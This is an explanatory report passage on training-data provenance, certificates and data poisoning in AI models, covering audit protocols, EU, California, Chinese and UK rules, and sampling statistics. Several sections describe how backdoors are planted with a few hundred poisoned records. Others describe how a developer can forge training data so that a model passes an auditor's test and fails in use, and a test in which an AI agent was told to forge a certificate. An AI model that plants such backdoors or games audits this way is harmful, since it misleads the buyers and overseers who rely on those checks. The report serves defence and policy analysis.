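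A developer might also train repeatedly until no replay happened to check a false step. Liu and Sharma reply that with 1% of steps replayed, this would take 100 full training runs on average. They seem to have reversed the odds, since a run with one false step would escape detection 99% of the time. Their better defence is a rule that the auditor registers every run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

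### What the record assumes

The recording program runs on the computer of the developer it is supposed to check. In the version that Liu and Sharma analyse mathematically, a cryptographic proof shows that the program ran as written. The version they built is much faster, and it scrambles the program's code so that the developer can't easily read it, change it or extract its signing keys. They call this an engineering assumption. To test this version, they gave the software to an AI agent and told it to produce a false certificate. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours. They don't present this as a professional security audit, and a company with a lot to gain could try for much longer.

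The certificate also covers only the training done after the starting point. To allow for fine-tuning, Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting model. They assume that a developer can't hide much in it because the auditor can inspect it. This is a strong assumption, because inspection is poor at finding backdoors in large models. Someone could train a model on poisoned data without any record, declare the result as the starting point, and then obtain a valid certificate for further training on clean data. To rule this out, the auditor would need certificates for all training back to the random initial parameters.

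### Honest training on forged data

Even if all these technical gaps were closed and the developer could prove that it had trained on the committed data, a customer could not conclude that the model is good. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this conclusion doesn't follow even when the developer also proves that the model passed a test and every proof is sound.

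Their example is an insurance company that saves money by denying claims and has to prove to an auditor that its model is accurate. The company knows the auditor's test cases in advance, perhaps because they come from a public dataset. It builds its training data as follows:

1. It includes every test case with the correct answer.
2. Around each test case, it adds invented cases that are almost identical, and labels all of them "deny".
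3. It trains a decision tree on the result, exactly as the rules require.

The tree learns to answer the test cases correctly and to deny nearly everything else. The company can truthfully prove that it followed the training procedure and that the model passed the audit. On real datasets, the most successful of these attacks produced models that scored over 99% on the auditor's cases and under 30% on new cases of the same kind. A similar attack made a model appear to treat men and women fairly during the audit, though it was almost completely unfair afterwards. Statistically comparing the training data with the test cases didn't help, because the company could add copies of the test cases to the training data until the two looked alike.

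Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were open to this kind of attack, and three more would be if the auditor used public data, as their designers had suggested. The cryptography is not at fault, but it certifies only how a model did on one particular set of cases, and people want to know how the model will do on others.

Their remedy is to have the company commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. With 10,000 cases, an auditor would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing a model whose true error rate was more than four percentage points above the permitted limit. This works well for checking accuracy but would do little to detect a backdoor. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 fresh cases have only about a 1% chance of including it, and a single wrong answer wouldn't fail the model anyway.

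Luck and colleagues distinguish their attack from ordinary data poisoning because the developer is the attacker, not the victim. The weakness is the same, though. They describe the wrongdoing as "upstream of anything" that such a protocol certifies. For one of the schemes, they suggest that independent people could each sign their own record, so that a company couldn't duplicate or invent data. That would again raise the questions of who holds the signing keys and whether the signers were honest.

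### Poison in the declared data

These methods help little when the developer is honest but the data is poisoned. Supplier 14's 250 records are in the file that the supplier signed, and the developer declares the whole file. Choi and colleagues' test would show that the model had memorised the records about as expected. The fine-tuning proof would confirm that they belong to the Merkle tree and that the training program handled them according to the rules. Any replayed step would match, because the developer did train on them. Each method would therefore correctly accept the model, even though it contains a backdoor.

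Once someone has identified the poison, however, a proof of training data is much more useful than a manifest. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and model, proves that the model came from the data, and can later answer an auditor's questions about the hidden data with further proofs. An auditor who knew the trigger could ask how many records contain it. With a training witness, a developer that had retrained its model without Supplier 14's file could let the hospital search the chain for the 250 records and see that they were gone. The search matches only exact wording, so it would miss a paraphrase, and somebody must already know which text to look for.

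## What must developers document or certify about their training data?

Most laws and official guidance on training data ask developers to describe where the data came from, how they selected it and what they did to it. Some also ask developers to secure the data by checking its contents or taking other measures against poisoning. This is much less than asking for proof that the data is free of poisoning. The developer who bought from 20 suppliers could describe its data completely while Supplier 14's backdoor records stayed in the dataset.

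### Describing data under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are part of products that already need outside approval, such as certain medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients or screening job applicants. A hospital might therefore buy a high-risk triage system and an appointment-booking assistant that isn't high-risk.

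Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires data governance practices that deal with "data collection processes and the origin of data", and with preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning. It prescribes no format and doesn't mention signatures, so developers can choose among the formats described earlier. The technical documentation required by Annex IV must include, where relevant, datasheets that give the provenance of the training data and explain how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it.

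Article 10 also requires datasets to suit the system's purpose and adequately represent the people or situations it will deal with. They must be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The summary at the top of the same page omits this qualification and says the data must be free of errors, though it adds that the summaries aren't binding.

Some poison would violate even the qualified rule. The 48 trucks that Dahme relabelled as cars were plainly errors. But the poisoned answers in the Phantom Transfer attack were mostly correct, if terse. One described an API as "A software intermediary", which would be hard to call an error. The specific problem that Article 10 tells developers to look for in their data is bias, not sabotage.

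Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data, how the developer obtained and filtered it, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

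All developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must also publish a summary of their training content. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed. For text and images scraped from the web, the AI Office's template calls for large developers to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. An expired domain an attacker bought for a few dollars would probably have too little content to be listed.

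### Securing data under the same Act

The Act addresses poisoning separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs or performance. The developer's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or any pre-trained components.

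Suppose the developer who bought from 20 suppliers sells its model as part of an emergency triage system. The developer has 22 signed manifests, with the suppliers' descriptions of their sources. If it adds a few pages on how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data, it should have everything that Article 10 and Annex IV require on origin and provenance. The 250 backdoor records don't make this documentation false or incomplete, because they came from Supplier 14, whose file the documentation correctly lists.

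The same documentation is only part of what the developer needs under Article 15. The signed hashes and supplier list help with later tampering and with removing a bad file, but they don't help prevent or detect poison added before Supplier 14 signed. For that, the developer would need other measures, such as content filters or a vote among models trained on different suppliers' data. The Act lets the developer decide what suits "the relevant circumstances and the risks". Annex IV has a separate entry for cybersecurity measures, so an inspector could find documentation that covers provenance fully but contains almost nothing on security.

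Complying with Article 15 doesn't show that a developer's data is clean, because the article requires measures, not a particular result. A developer whose sensible filters missed the 250 records might still have complied. The reference to third parties also limits the rule. A freelance writer who plants a backdoor at Supplier 14 is probably an unauthorised third party, but a developer that deliberately poisons its own model isn't a third party.

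Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk come under Article 55, which requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without mentioning data poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both articles. The maker of the triage system therefore has to consider whether someone poisoned the underlying language model, while the Act places no express duty to prevent poisoning on the company that trained that model.

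### When the EU's rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in the national arrangements for assessing compliance. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows.

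| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Article 53, for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for Annex III uses such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 10 and 15, for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

At the end of 2026, developers of general-purpose models therefore already have to describe their data, but the rule on data poisoning will not apply to anyone for another year. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A triage system that a private hospital bought in early 2027 could stay outside both articles as long as its design does not change significantly.

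The technical standard that should explain what Article 15 requires in practice isn't finished. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* lists the draft as prEN 18282 and describes its scope in almost exactly the article's words on data poisoning. Once the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the law. The final text may therefore determine how much checking of training data counts as appropriate.

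A system can also meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the European Union regulation by meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. This applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

The AI Act also requires a declaration, which is a type of certificate. In it, the developer declares that the system meets the Act's requirements, not that the training data is free of poison. For most Annex III uses, the developer assesses its own system before signing.

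For AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, the amended Act lets the AI Office enter premises, copy data and records, and fine companies for misleading answers. These powers should discourage developers from inventing provenance records, but they don't help with Supplier 14, whose file the developer has described accurately.

### California's public description

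California's AB 2013, a law passed in 2024, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to people in California, including those released as far back as 2022. The developer has to post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website, covering twelve points. Several of them overlap with an ordinary provenance record:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
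- the number of data points, which can be a rough range, and their types
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Most of the other points concern copyright and personal information. None of the twelve is about poisoning. The point about cleaning comes closest, but a developer can answer it by saying they removed duplicates to improve quality, without reporting whether they looked for planted records or found any.

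The developer in the example could comply by naming its 20 suppliers, reporting about a million records and filling in the dates. The names might help a customer who later heard that Supplier 14 had sold poisoned data. They might also help an attacker choose a supplier to infiltrate, which is a reason to show the more detailed records only to auditors. The law exempts some sensitive systems from publication, including those that only a federal body uses for national security or defence.

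### China's source records and sampled checks

China has gone further in combining the two duties. Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers the data, and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) covers public AI services more broadly. Both are recommended standards (GB/T), but the services standard is meant to support official filing and registration, so companies may find it hard to ignore. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published its English translation, doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

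The data standard is specific about what developers must record:

- For a website, they record its address.
- For data from another organisation or person, they record the dataset's name and origin and keep the contract or licence.
- For data from users, they record the user's permission, the name of the service and an identifier for the user.
- For fine-tuning data that a generative AI service produced, they record the provider, the version, the date and an identifier for the data.

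Under the last rule, a developer would have to disclose that Gemma 3 had written a set of training answers, but not that the model had been secretly instructed to love the United Kingdom, because instructions aren't on the list.

Developers must also attach this information to the individual samples. An assessor draws at least 1,000 samples for each type of source and checks that each sample includes it. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation standard on services, developers may not use commercial data unless the seller provides commitments on its source, quality and safety, with supporting material that the developer must review. The 20 suppliers' manifests would probably be useful here, though a strict assessor might not accept a signed statement without support.

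Another rule requires several sources for each type of data, with at least 1% from each. Taken literally, this would allow no more than 100 sources of English text, so it probably refers to broad kinds of source rather than individual websites. A defence against poisoning would need to cap each source's share, but this rule sets only a minimum, so a developer could buy 99% of its data from one supplier and still comply.

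Both standards also require checks of the data's contents for illegal or harmful material. The standard on services lists risks that include incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and copyright infringement.

| Check | Amount checked | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% bad |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
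| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A sample of 4,000 is a sensible size for measuring something common. If 4% of a dataset is pornographic, the share in the sample will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of that. It is much less useful for finding something rare. In the purchase of a million records, 250 are poisoned, or 0.025%. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one of them is

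1 − (1 − 0.00025)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The assessor would need to sample about 12,000 records for a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned record, and would then have to recognise it. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical pretraining set of 100 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be far harder to find. If all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 87 billion documents, and a sample of 4,000 would have roughly a 1 in 87,000 chance of including a poisoned one.

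The limits on bad items matter even more than the sample sizes. A sample of 4,000 passes with up to 160 bad items. The software check would cover 100,000 of the million records and allow 2,000 bad ones, so the dataset could pass even if the software flagged all 250 poisoned ones. Supplier 14's own file is 0.5% poison, a tenth of the limit for each source. These limits make sense for offensive material, because a little of it in the training data may do little harm, but a backdoor can work with a few hundred documents.

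The list of risks doesn't include poisoning, but it does include false and harmful information, so propaganda from the Pravda network might count if the assessor recognised it.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's data standard has a separate clause on poisoning. It describes two attacks, one that adds many mislabelled or irrelevant records to make a model worse, and one that adds records with particular features to produce wrong answers on particular inputs. The clause says developers should detect such data and repair or remove it, but it uses the Chinese word for a recommendation, while most neighbouring clauses use the word for a requirement. Assessors look in the system logs for signs that the developer has identified and dealt with poisoned data, but this item is optional, so a developer can pass without it.

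Two mandatory rules come closer to the problem. The first covers fine-tuning data for specialist fields, such as medicine, and requires developers to have a way to find and deal with statements that are wrong, subtly misleading, invented or tampered with. This could catch false medical advice, but probably not a correct answer that follows a trigger. The second, in the standard on services, requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning or machine unlearning. Developers must therefore inspect the model but are only advised to look for poison in the data, even though finding an unknown backdoor in a large language model is still an unsolved problem and unlearning often fails to remove one.

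### Why record public sources at all?

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) warns that public training data may contain poison, and that its discovery is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". The code therefore says that developers must document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they used it. At a minimum, they should record the source, such as the web page's address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports an attack, developers can use these records to check whether it was in their data, even if earlier checks missed it.

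Suppose a researcher announces that a domain changed hands in March and served poisoned images until June. A developer with these records can search for the domain, find that it downloaded 300 images from there in April, and remove them before the next training run. If it had recorded only "images from the public web", it would have to search the images themselves or guess. The time of download also matters, as in the earlier example where a Wikipedia article contained a false sentence from 14:00 to 14:50. A developer who knew that its copy dated from 14:20 would know that it had the false version.

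The code is voluntary, although it uses "shall" for what it calls requirements and "should" for recommendations. In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI adopted almost the same text as a formal European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The British government plans to update its code to match, according to a notice on Wired-Gov.

An address and a time identify a download but not its contents. Developers who follow the standard must publish hashes of the model components they share with others, but they don't have to hash each item of training data. A search by address misses copies of the same text on other sites, and networks like Pravda publish a lot of copies. A developer who stored a hash with each address could also find exact copies.

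The strict wording applies only to public data. For data that a developer buys, such as Supplier 14's file, the standard only recommends naming the sources in the documentation. This seems backwards for anyone who has to remove a bad supplier's data, since a buyer can get a much better record from a company than from an anonymous web page.

The ETSI standard also requires developers to secure their data, not just document it. They must analyse threats to their systems, though the standard only recommends that they include data poisoning. They must also check and clean their data, and do so again each time they revise a model in response to user feedback. If they identify a threat they can't resolve, such as poisoning, they must tell the organisation that runs the system (a hospital, for example), which must then tell its users. According to the standard, AI systems will remain riskier than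 other systems even after developers have applied controls.

### Two certificates in the joint guidance

The May 2025 guidance by the NSA and its partner agencies recommends the most detailed records and is the only one of these documents to recommend certificates about malicious data. It isn't a law, and the agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

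A developer that kept the signed, append-only provenance database that the guidance recommends would work roughly like this:

1. Before accepting a dataset, check "as much as possible" that it contains nothing malicious or inaccurate, and don't store anything suspicious.
2. Sign the dataset on arrival.
3. Store every lasting change, such as a cropped image, as a new entry with a note of what changed.
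4. Verify the database's certificate whenever a training run opens it. If the check fails, stop the training and audit the whole database.

Steps 2 to 4 would protect the developer very well against an employee who tampered with the data in storage. The developer would have to catch Supplier 14's records in step 1, the only step without a definite test. The agencies concede that developers may need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with a database that only allows additions. A developer could probably delete the data and keep its hash in the log.

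The guidance then recommends certification, in two quite different wordings. Buyers should "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" that a provider's datasets or models are free from "known compromised data", and companies that build on someone else's model should get a similar assurance about its training data. Under the advice on curated web datasets, curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that "at the time of publication, the dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material".

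The first certificate depends on what somebody knows, but the guidance doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. If nobody in charge at Supplier 14 had heard of the 250 records, the company could sign it honestly, even though the freelance writer who planted the records knew about them. The guidance also doesn't specify how thoroughly the supplier must check its data before signing. A supplier that never inspected its files would know of no compromised data and could sign as easily as one that had spent months on checks.

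The second certificate is about what the dataset contains, so the 250 records would make it false even if the company was honest. It is also much broader, because it covers inaccurate material as well as malicious material. The curator of a million posts from a motoring forum would have to vouch for the accuracy of every post.

The phrase "to the best of their ability" softens this, but it is unclear by how much. The curator might include the phrase in the certificate, so a buyer would know that it reflects the curator's best effort and is not a guarantee. Or the phrase might only describe how hard curators should try before signing, and the buyer would then receive an unqualified assurance that the dataset is clean. Two suppliers following the same guidance could therefore issue certificates that mean very different things.

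The second certificate describes the dataset on the day of publication, but the first has no stated date. What people know about a dataset can change while the dataset stays the same. If Supplier 14 signed the first certificate in March and someone discovered the 250 records in July, the certificate would still correctly describe what the supplier knew in March, but a buyer who read it in August could easily be misled. The agencies set out no procedure for updating or withdrawing the first certificate.

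Elsewhere, the guidance tells builders of large general models to make every effort to filter out malicious data, but calls this "a best-effort endeavor" and an active area of research in which it is impractical to prescribe precise methods. This is hard to reconcile with another passage, on web data, which makes organisations responsible for ensuring that no malicious or inaccurate material is present.

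Some of the methods it suggests are also outdated. One is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The agencies limit this advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor however much clean text surrounded them. A developer could follow the advice, accurately tell a customer that it had done so, and still have little protection against that kind of attack.

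The same passage on filtering suggests a more informative statement than either certificate. Ideally, curators and model developers would attest to the filtering methods they used and provide evidence, such as test results, of how well those methods work. Supplier 14 might then report that it planted 1,000 known backdoor records in a copy of its file and that its filter found 990. The hospital would learn how the supplier searched and how often it missed that kind of poison.

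## What can a certificate about training data truthfully say?

If a supplier reports how many planted records its filter found, somebody else can check that claim. Some certificates make much weaker claims that are easy to support, while others make claims that no supplier can know to be true. The table lists six certificates, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Certificate | Evidence that would make it true | Who could issue it | What a buyer may conclude |
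|---|---|---|---|
| The data has not changed since 3 March | A hash logged publicly on that date that still matches | Anyone with the data and the log entry | Nobody altered the data after 3 March |
| These 20 companies supplied it | Valid signatures, and checks on who owns the keys | The developer | Whom to question, and whose data to remove, if something goes wrong |
| It contains no known compromised data | A search against named lists of bad sources and records | The supplier or developer | Nothing in the data matched those lists on the day of the search |
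| These filters ran, and they catch 99% of test poison | Logs of the filtering, and results on planted samples | The supplier or developer, preferably with an outside tester | Little poison of the tested kinds is likely to remain |
| An audit sample contained no poison that the auditor recognised | A random draw from the final data, and the auditor's findings | An independent auditor | Poison that this auditor would recognise is rare |
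| It contains no poison | Knowledge of every contributor's purpose and every record's effect | Nobody | The issuer is willing to make a promise |

The order isn't strict, since a well-tested filter may be better evidence than an audit by someone who doesn't know what to look for. Every certificate should include the dataset's hash, because otherwise a supplier could certify one version and deliver another. A customer who cares about a model also needs evidence that the developer trained it on that dataset and nothing else.

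A certificate about "known" compromised data is only meaningful if the issuer names the lists it searched and the date of the search. For example, Supplier 14 could compare its sources with a list of Pravda domains, and its records with poison that researchers have published. This would miss new attacks, and the result would go out of date as people discovered more. But anybody with the file and the lists could repeat the search.

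Nobody can honestly state as fact that a dataset is free of poisoning, which is what the strongest certificate claims. A supplier that understood data poisoning would refuse to sign it or qualify it heavily, while a careless one might sign at once, so a buyer who insisted on it could end up with worse suppliers. The same words can be useful in a contract, though they still aren't evidence about what the data contains. If Supplier 14 promises to pay for retraining should anyone find poison in its file, it has a reason to look harder.

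### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose that an auditor draws n records at random, recognises poison perfectly and finds none. If a share p of the dataset were poisoned, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of a dataset's records is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no poisoned ones is about (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If all n sampled records are clean, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the poisoned share of the dataset is below 3/n. With 4,000 clean records, the limit is 0.075%, which still allows for up to 750 poisoned records in a million.

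The auditor needs a much larger sample to rule out 250 poisoned records. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a person takes one minute to check a record.

| Dataset | Share if 250 records are poisoned | Clean records needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier 14's file (50,000 records) | 0.5% | 600 | 10 hours |
| The whole purchase (1 million) | 0.025% | 12,000 | 200 hours |
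| A larger dataset (1 billion) | 0.000025% | 12 million | 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years |

In each case the auditor has to check about 1.2% of the records. Smaller attacks require checking more of the dataset, about 26% to exclude ten poisoned records and 95% to exclude a single one.

Supplier records can reduce this work. If the developer has reason to worry about one new supplier, it can spend ten hours checking that supplier's file instead of 200 checking the whole purchase.

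The 95% means that a file with 250 poisoned records would pass no more than about one time in 20, not that a file that passes has a 95% chance of being clean. That chance also depends on how likely poisoning was before the test. Under the earlier assumption, each supplier has a 2% chance of delivering a file that somebody poisoned before signing. If the poisoned files contained 250 bad records each, a clean sample of 600 records would reduce that to about 0.1%.

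The supplier mustn't know in advance which records the auditor will check, or it could keep poison out of the sample. Supplier 14 would therefore publish the root of its Merkle tree before the auditor chose 600 record numbers at random. The supplier would then hand over those records with their proofs of membership, so it couldn't swap any of them.

### When the auditor can miss poison

Real auditors don't recognise all poison. If an auditor recognises each poisoned record with probability s, independently of the others, the limit rises to

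3 / (s × n)

An auditor who recognizes only half of the poisoned records they check needs twice the sample, or 24,000 of the million purchased records. One who recognizes a tenth needs about 120,000. If s, the share recognized, is below about 1.2%, even checking all million records gives less than a 95% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones. A rate near this is plausible, since a judge that knew how the Phantom Transfer attack worked flagged only 1.4% of the records in one of the attack's datasets.

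Assuming that the auditor's misses are independent is probably too optimistic because, as with filters, poison that gets past the auditor once may get past every time. A sample of 600 records from Supplier 14's file would contain three poisoned ones on average, and the auditor could read all three and pass them.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the auditor can't recognise this kind of attack at all. The auditor then has at least a 30% chance of missing it, however many records they read. A clean sample of 600 would lower the buyer's 2% estimate to about 0.7%, and a clean reading of the entire file would lower it only to 0.6%. At that point, hiring a second auditor with different methods would be better than paying the first to read more.

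False alarms make the result harder to report. An auditor who wrongly flags one clean record in a thousand would flag about 12 harmless records in a sample of 12,000, while the sample would contain only about three poisoned ones. Somebody then has to decide which flagged records are harmless. A certificate that states only that the auditor "found nothing" may leave out several such decisions, so it should give the number of flagged records and the reasons for clearing them.

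### Testing a filter with planted poison

Developers can measure s instead of guessing it by planting known malicious samples. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planted samples mainly to protect the filter itself. An insider could replace a developer's filter with a less accurate version, or tamper with the data used to build it, and planted samples that suddenly get through would reveal this.

For a certificate, the tester adds known poison to a copy of the dataset and counts how much the filter finds. Using a copy keeps the planted poison out of training. If the filter finds 990 of 1,000 planted samples, it missed 1%, and its true miss rate for samples like these is probably below 1.7%. If it finds all 1,000, the 3/n rule applies again, and the miss rate is probably below 0.3%.

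The phrase "samples like these" matters because a filter may catch some kinds of poisoned record more often than others. Suppose that 900 of the planted records used nonsense words as triggers and the filter found them all, while the other 100 used ordinary phrases and it found 90. The overall rate is 99%, but an attacker who used an ordinary phrase would get one record in ten past the filter. A supplier can therefore improve its score by planting more of the easy kind, so a useful certificate gives a separate rate for each kind. It should also give the share of clean data that the filter removes. Banerjee and Aarne note that many filters with strong results in controlled tests are impractical at scale because they throw away too much harmless data.

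The supplier also shouldn't see the test in advance, or it could tune its filter to the planted records. Luck and colleagues report that companies typically see the test data before another company audits their models. Their remedy for model audits would work here too. The supplier should commit to a version of the filter before an outside tester prepares new samples.

Disclosing how a filter was tested conflicts a little with the advice to keep filters secret. A supplier can publish catch rates without explaining how its filter works, but a detailed list of the poison it tested for would help an attacker see what it had not tested for. The supplier might give the full list only to the auditor.

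### Inviting outsiders to attack

Planted samples represent attacks that someone has already listed. In a poisoning exercise, outside experts devise their own attacks and try to get them past a developer's defences and into a model. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund such exercises regularly. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate.

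They would split the work between two groups. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developer's data stores and computers. Private security firms (they suggest Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits) would try to poison a model, assuming a successful break-in or some other level of access. The firms would start with full access, plenty of time and complete knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one to find out how strong the defences must be for the developer to reliably detect and block the attacks.

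Attempts by outside firms to poison a test model are probably the best available evidence about attacks the developer hasn't thought of. But they test the developer's defences and don't show whether a particular dataset is clean. Even if three firms fail to poison a test model in June, a freelance writer may already have poisoned a real file in March.

The firms would attack a replica, because a successful attack on a real training run could cost millions, but Banerjee and Aarne worry that the replica may not be realistic enough. They are also unsure how to test attacks on pretraining, since the planted behaviour has to survive all later stages of training. They want the results classified, with only anonymised lessons shared among companies, to avoid giving adversaries a guide. This is sensible for security, but the hospital might then learn only that an exercise had taken place.

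### A certificate that Supplier 14 could sign

With evidence of these kinds, Supplier 14 might write something like this:

> This certificate covers the 50,000 records under the Merkle root given below. Our staff and four contractors wrote them. On 3 March we compared them with the two lists named below and found no match. Our filter caught all 500 test records with nonsense triggers and 450 of the 500 with ordinary phrases as triggers. It also flagged 0.2% of clean records. An outside auditor then chose 600 records at random and recognised no poison in them.

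Every sentence in the certificate could be true with the 250 backdoor records still in the file, if the filter and the auditor both missed this attack, and the certificate's wording doesn't rule this out. The developer can use the certificate to see what the supplier checked and how well, and then decide whether to do more, for example by testing for triggers the supplier left out.

### What existing certificates cover

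The certificates that companies can already get cover matters other than poisoning. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that launched in January 2024 with nine companies already certified, vouches that generative AI developers have permission to use their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all the data to be under a suitable contract or open licence, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. Any model used to generate synthetic training data must meet the same conditions. The developer must also have a robust process for checking suppliers' rights and recording which data went into each model.

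Those records would help trace poison, and the rule on synthetic data is useful because it also covers the data used to train the model that generated it. But none of the requirements mentions poisoning. Supplier 14's file would qualify if the freelance writer had signed a proper contract, and an attacker could satisfy the licensing rule by publishing poisoned data under an open licence. Fairly Trained reviews a written submission, asks for more information if needed and re-evaluates every year.

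Fairly Trained's certificate is limited even on rights. The organisation says in its *FAQs* that the certificate covers consent, not compensation or credit, and isn't meant to settle whether individual creators must agree as well as the companies that license their work. It expects developers to report changes in their practices, and can withdraw a certificate if new information comes to light. A certificate about poisoning would need a similar rule, since people may discover the poison long after the sale.

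The other well-known certificate is based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023). It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI. Schellman's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024) quotes the standard's controls on data. One is to "define and document a process for recording the provenance of data", and another is to set requirements for data quality and make sure the data meets them. Schellman, which audits companies against the standard, mentions poisoning checks only as an example of how to check quality.

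An organisation can leave out some of the standard's listed controls if it gives reasons in a document called a statement of applicability. The certificate has to identify the version of that statement, so a buyer should ask to see that version and check whether the controls on data are included.

The rules for certifiers also limit what the certificate can mean. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces them in a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers:

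- The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.
- A company may not use the certification mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the certifier has approved a product.
- Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. It then decides whether it can audit the company adequately without it.
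- The certifier may not also advise the company on AI or information security.

A developer could therefore get a valid certificate without the auditor looking at its training data. The ban on giving advice would still be worth copying for data audits, because an auditor who had designed a supplier's filter would have a reason to overlook its failures.

Companies that issue or hold the certificate describe it in similarly narrow terms. BSI, the British standards body, which also certifies companies, says the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its certificate covers its AI management process for a listed set of services, and that customers don't become certified by using them. If the hospital's developer trained its model on AWS, it couldn't present Amazon's certificate as its own, let alone as evidence about the 20 suppliers.

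### Should buyers require certificates?

The NSA guidance recommends that buyers consider demanding certificates, because bad data can compromise the model trained on it and any model later built on that one. It advises caution with any large model whose developer gives no assurances about its data, and describes the most reliable providers as those who give an assurance that they do everything possible to keep poisoned data out. It also says that certification has to start with the people who first assembled the dataset.

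In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley, who works on public policy at the University of Southampton, argues that Britain has no standard or certification process for trusted training datasets. Sackley adds that current safety audits look at what models produce and neglect what went into them, and that no single public body is responsible for the problem. Sackley proposes a national framework for proving that training data is "clean, verified, and auditable". Provenance records can make data much easier to audit, but they can't prove that it is clean.

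The stronger case for certificates is practical. A named person who signs one can be held to account if it proves false. If the certificate includes the dataset's hash, a warning about Supplier 14's file can quickly reach everyone who holds the same certificate. A company that has to report its filter's catch rate has a reason to improve it, particularly if its competitors report higher rates.

Critics worry most about false assurance. People interviewed and surveyed for the Open Data Institute's *Certifying trustworthiness* thought that certificates in general are an indicator and not a guarantee, provide only baseline trust and often aren't enough on their own. Luck and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security" when a certificate covers only how a model behaved during an audit. A hospital could easily get the same false sense of security from a certificate about data if its managers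 see that the developer has one but never read what it covers.

Cost is another objection. Banerjee and Aarne prefer voluntary security standards to mandatory audits so that companies can choose protections that suit their risks. They would apply their proposals only to the most advanced models, to spare smaller developers unnecessary expense. But they suggest that poisoning exercises could become mandatory by the third year for developers of these models who hold large federal contracts. They also expect government buyers to use the voluntary standards as benchmarks, which would put some pressure on companies without imposing a general legal duty.

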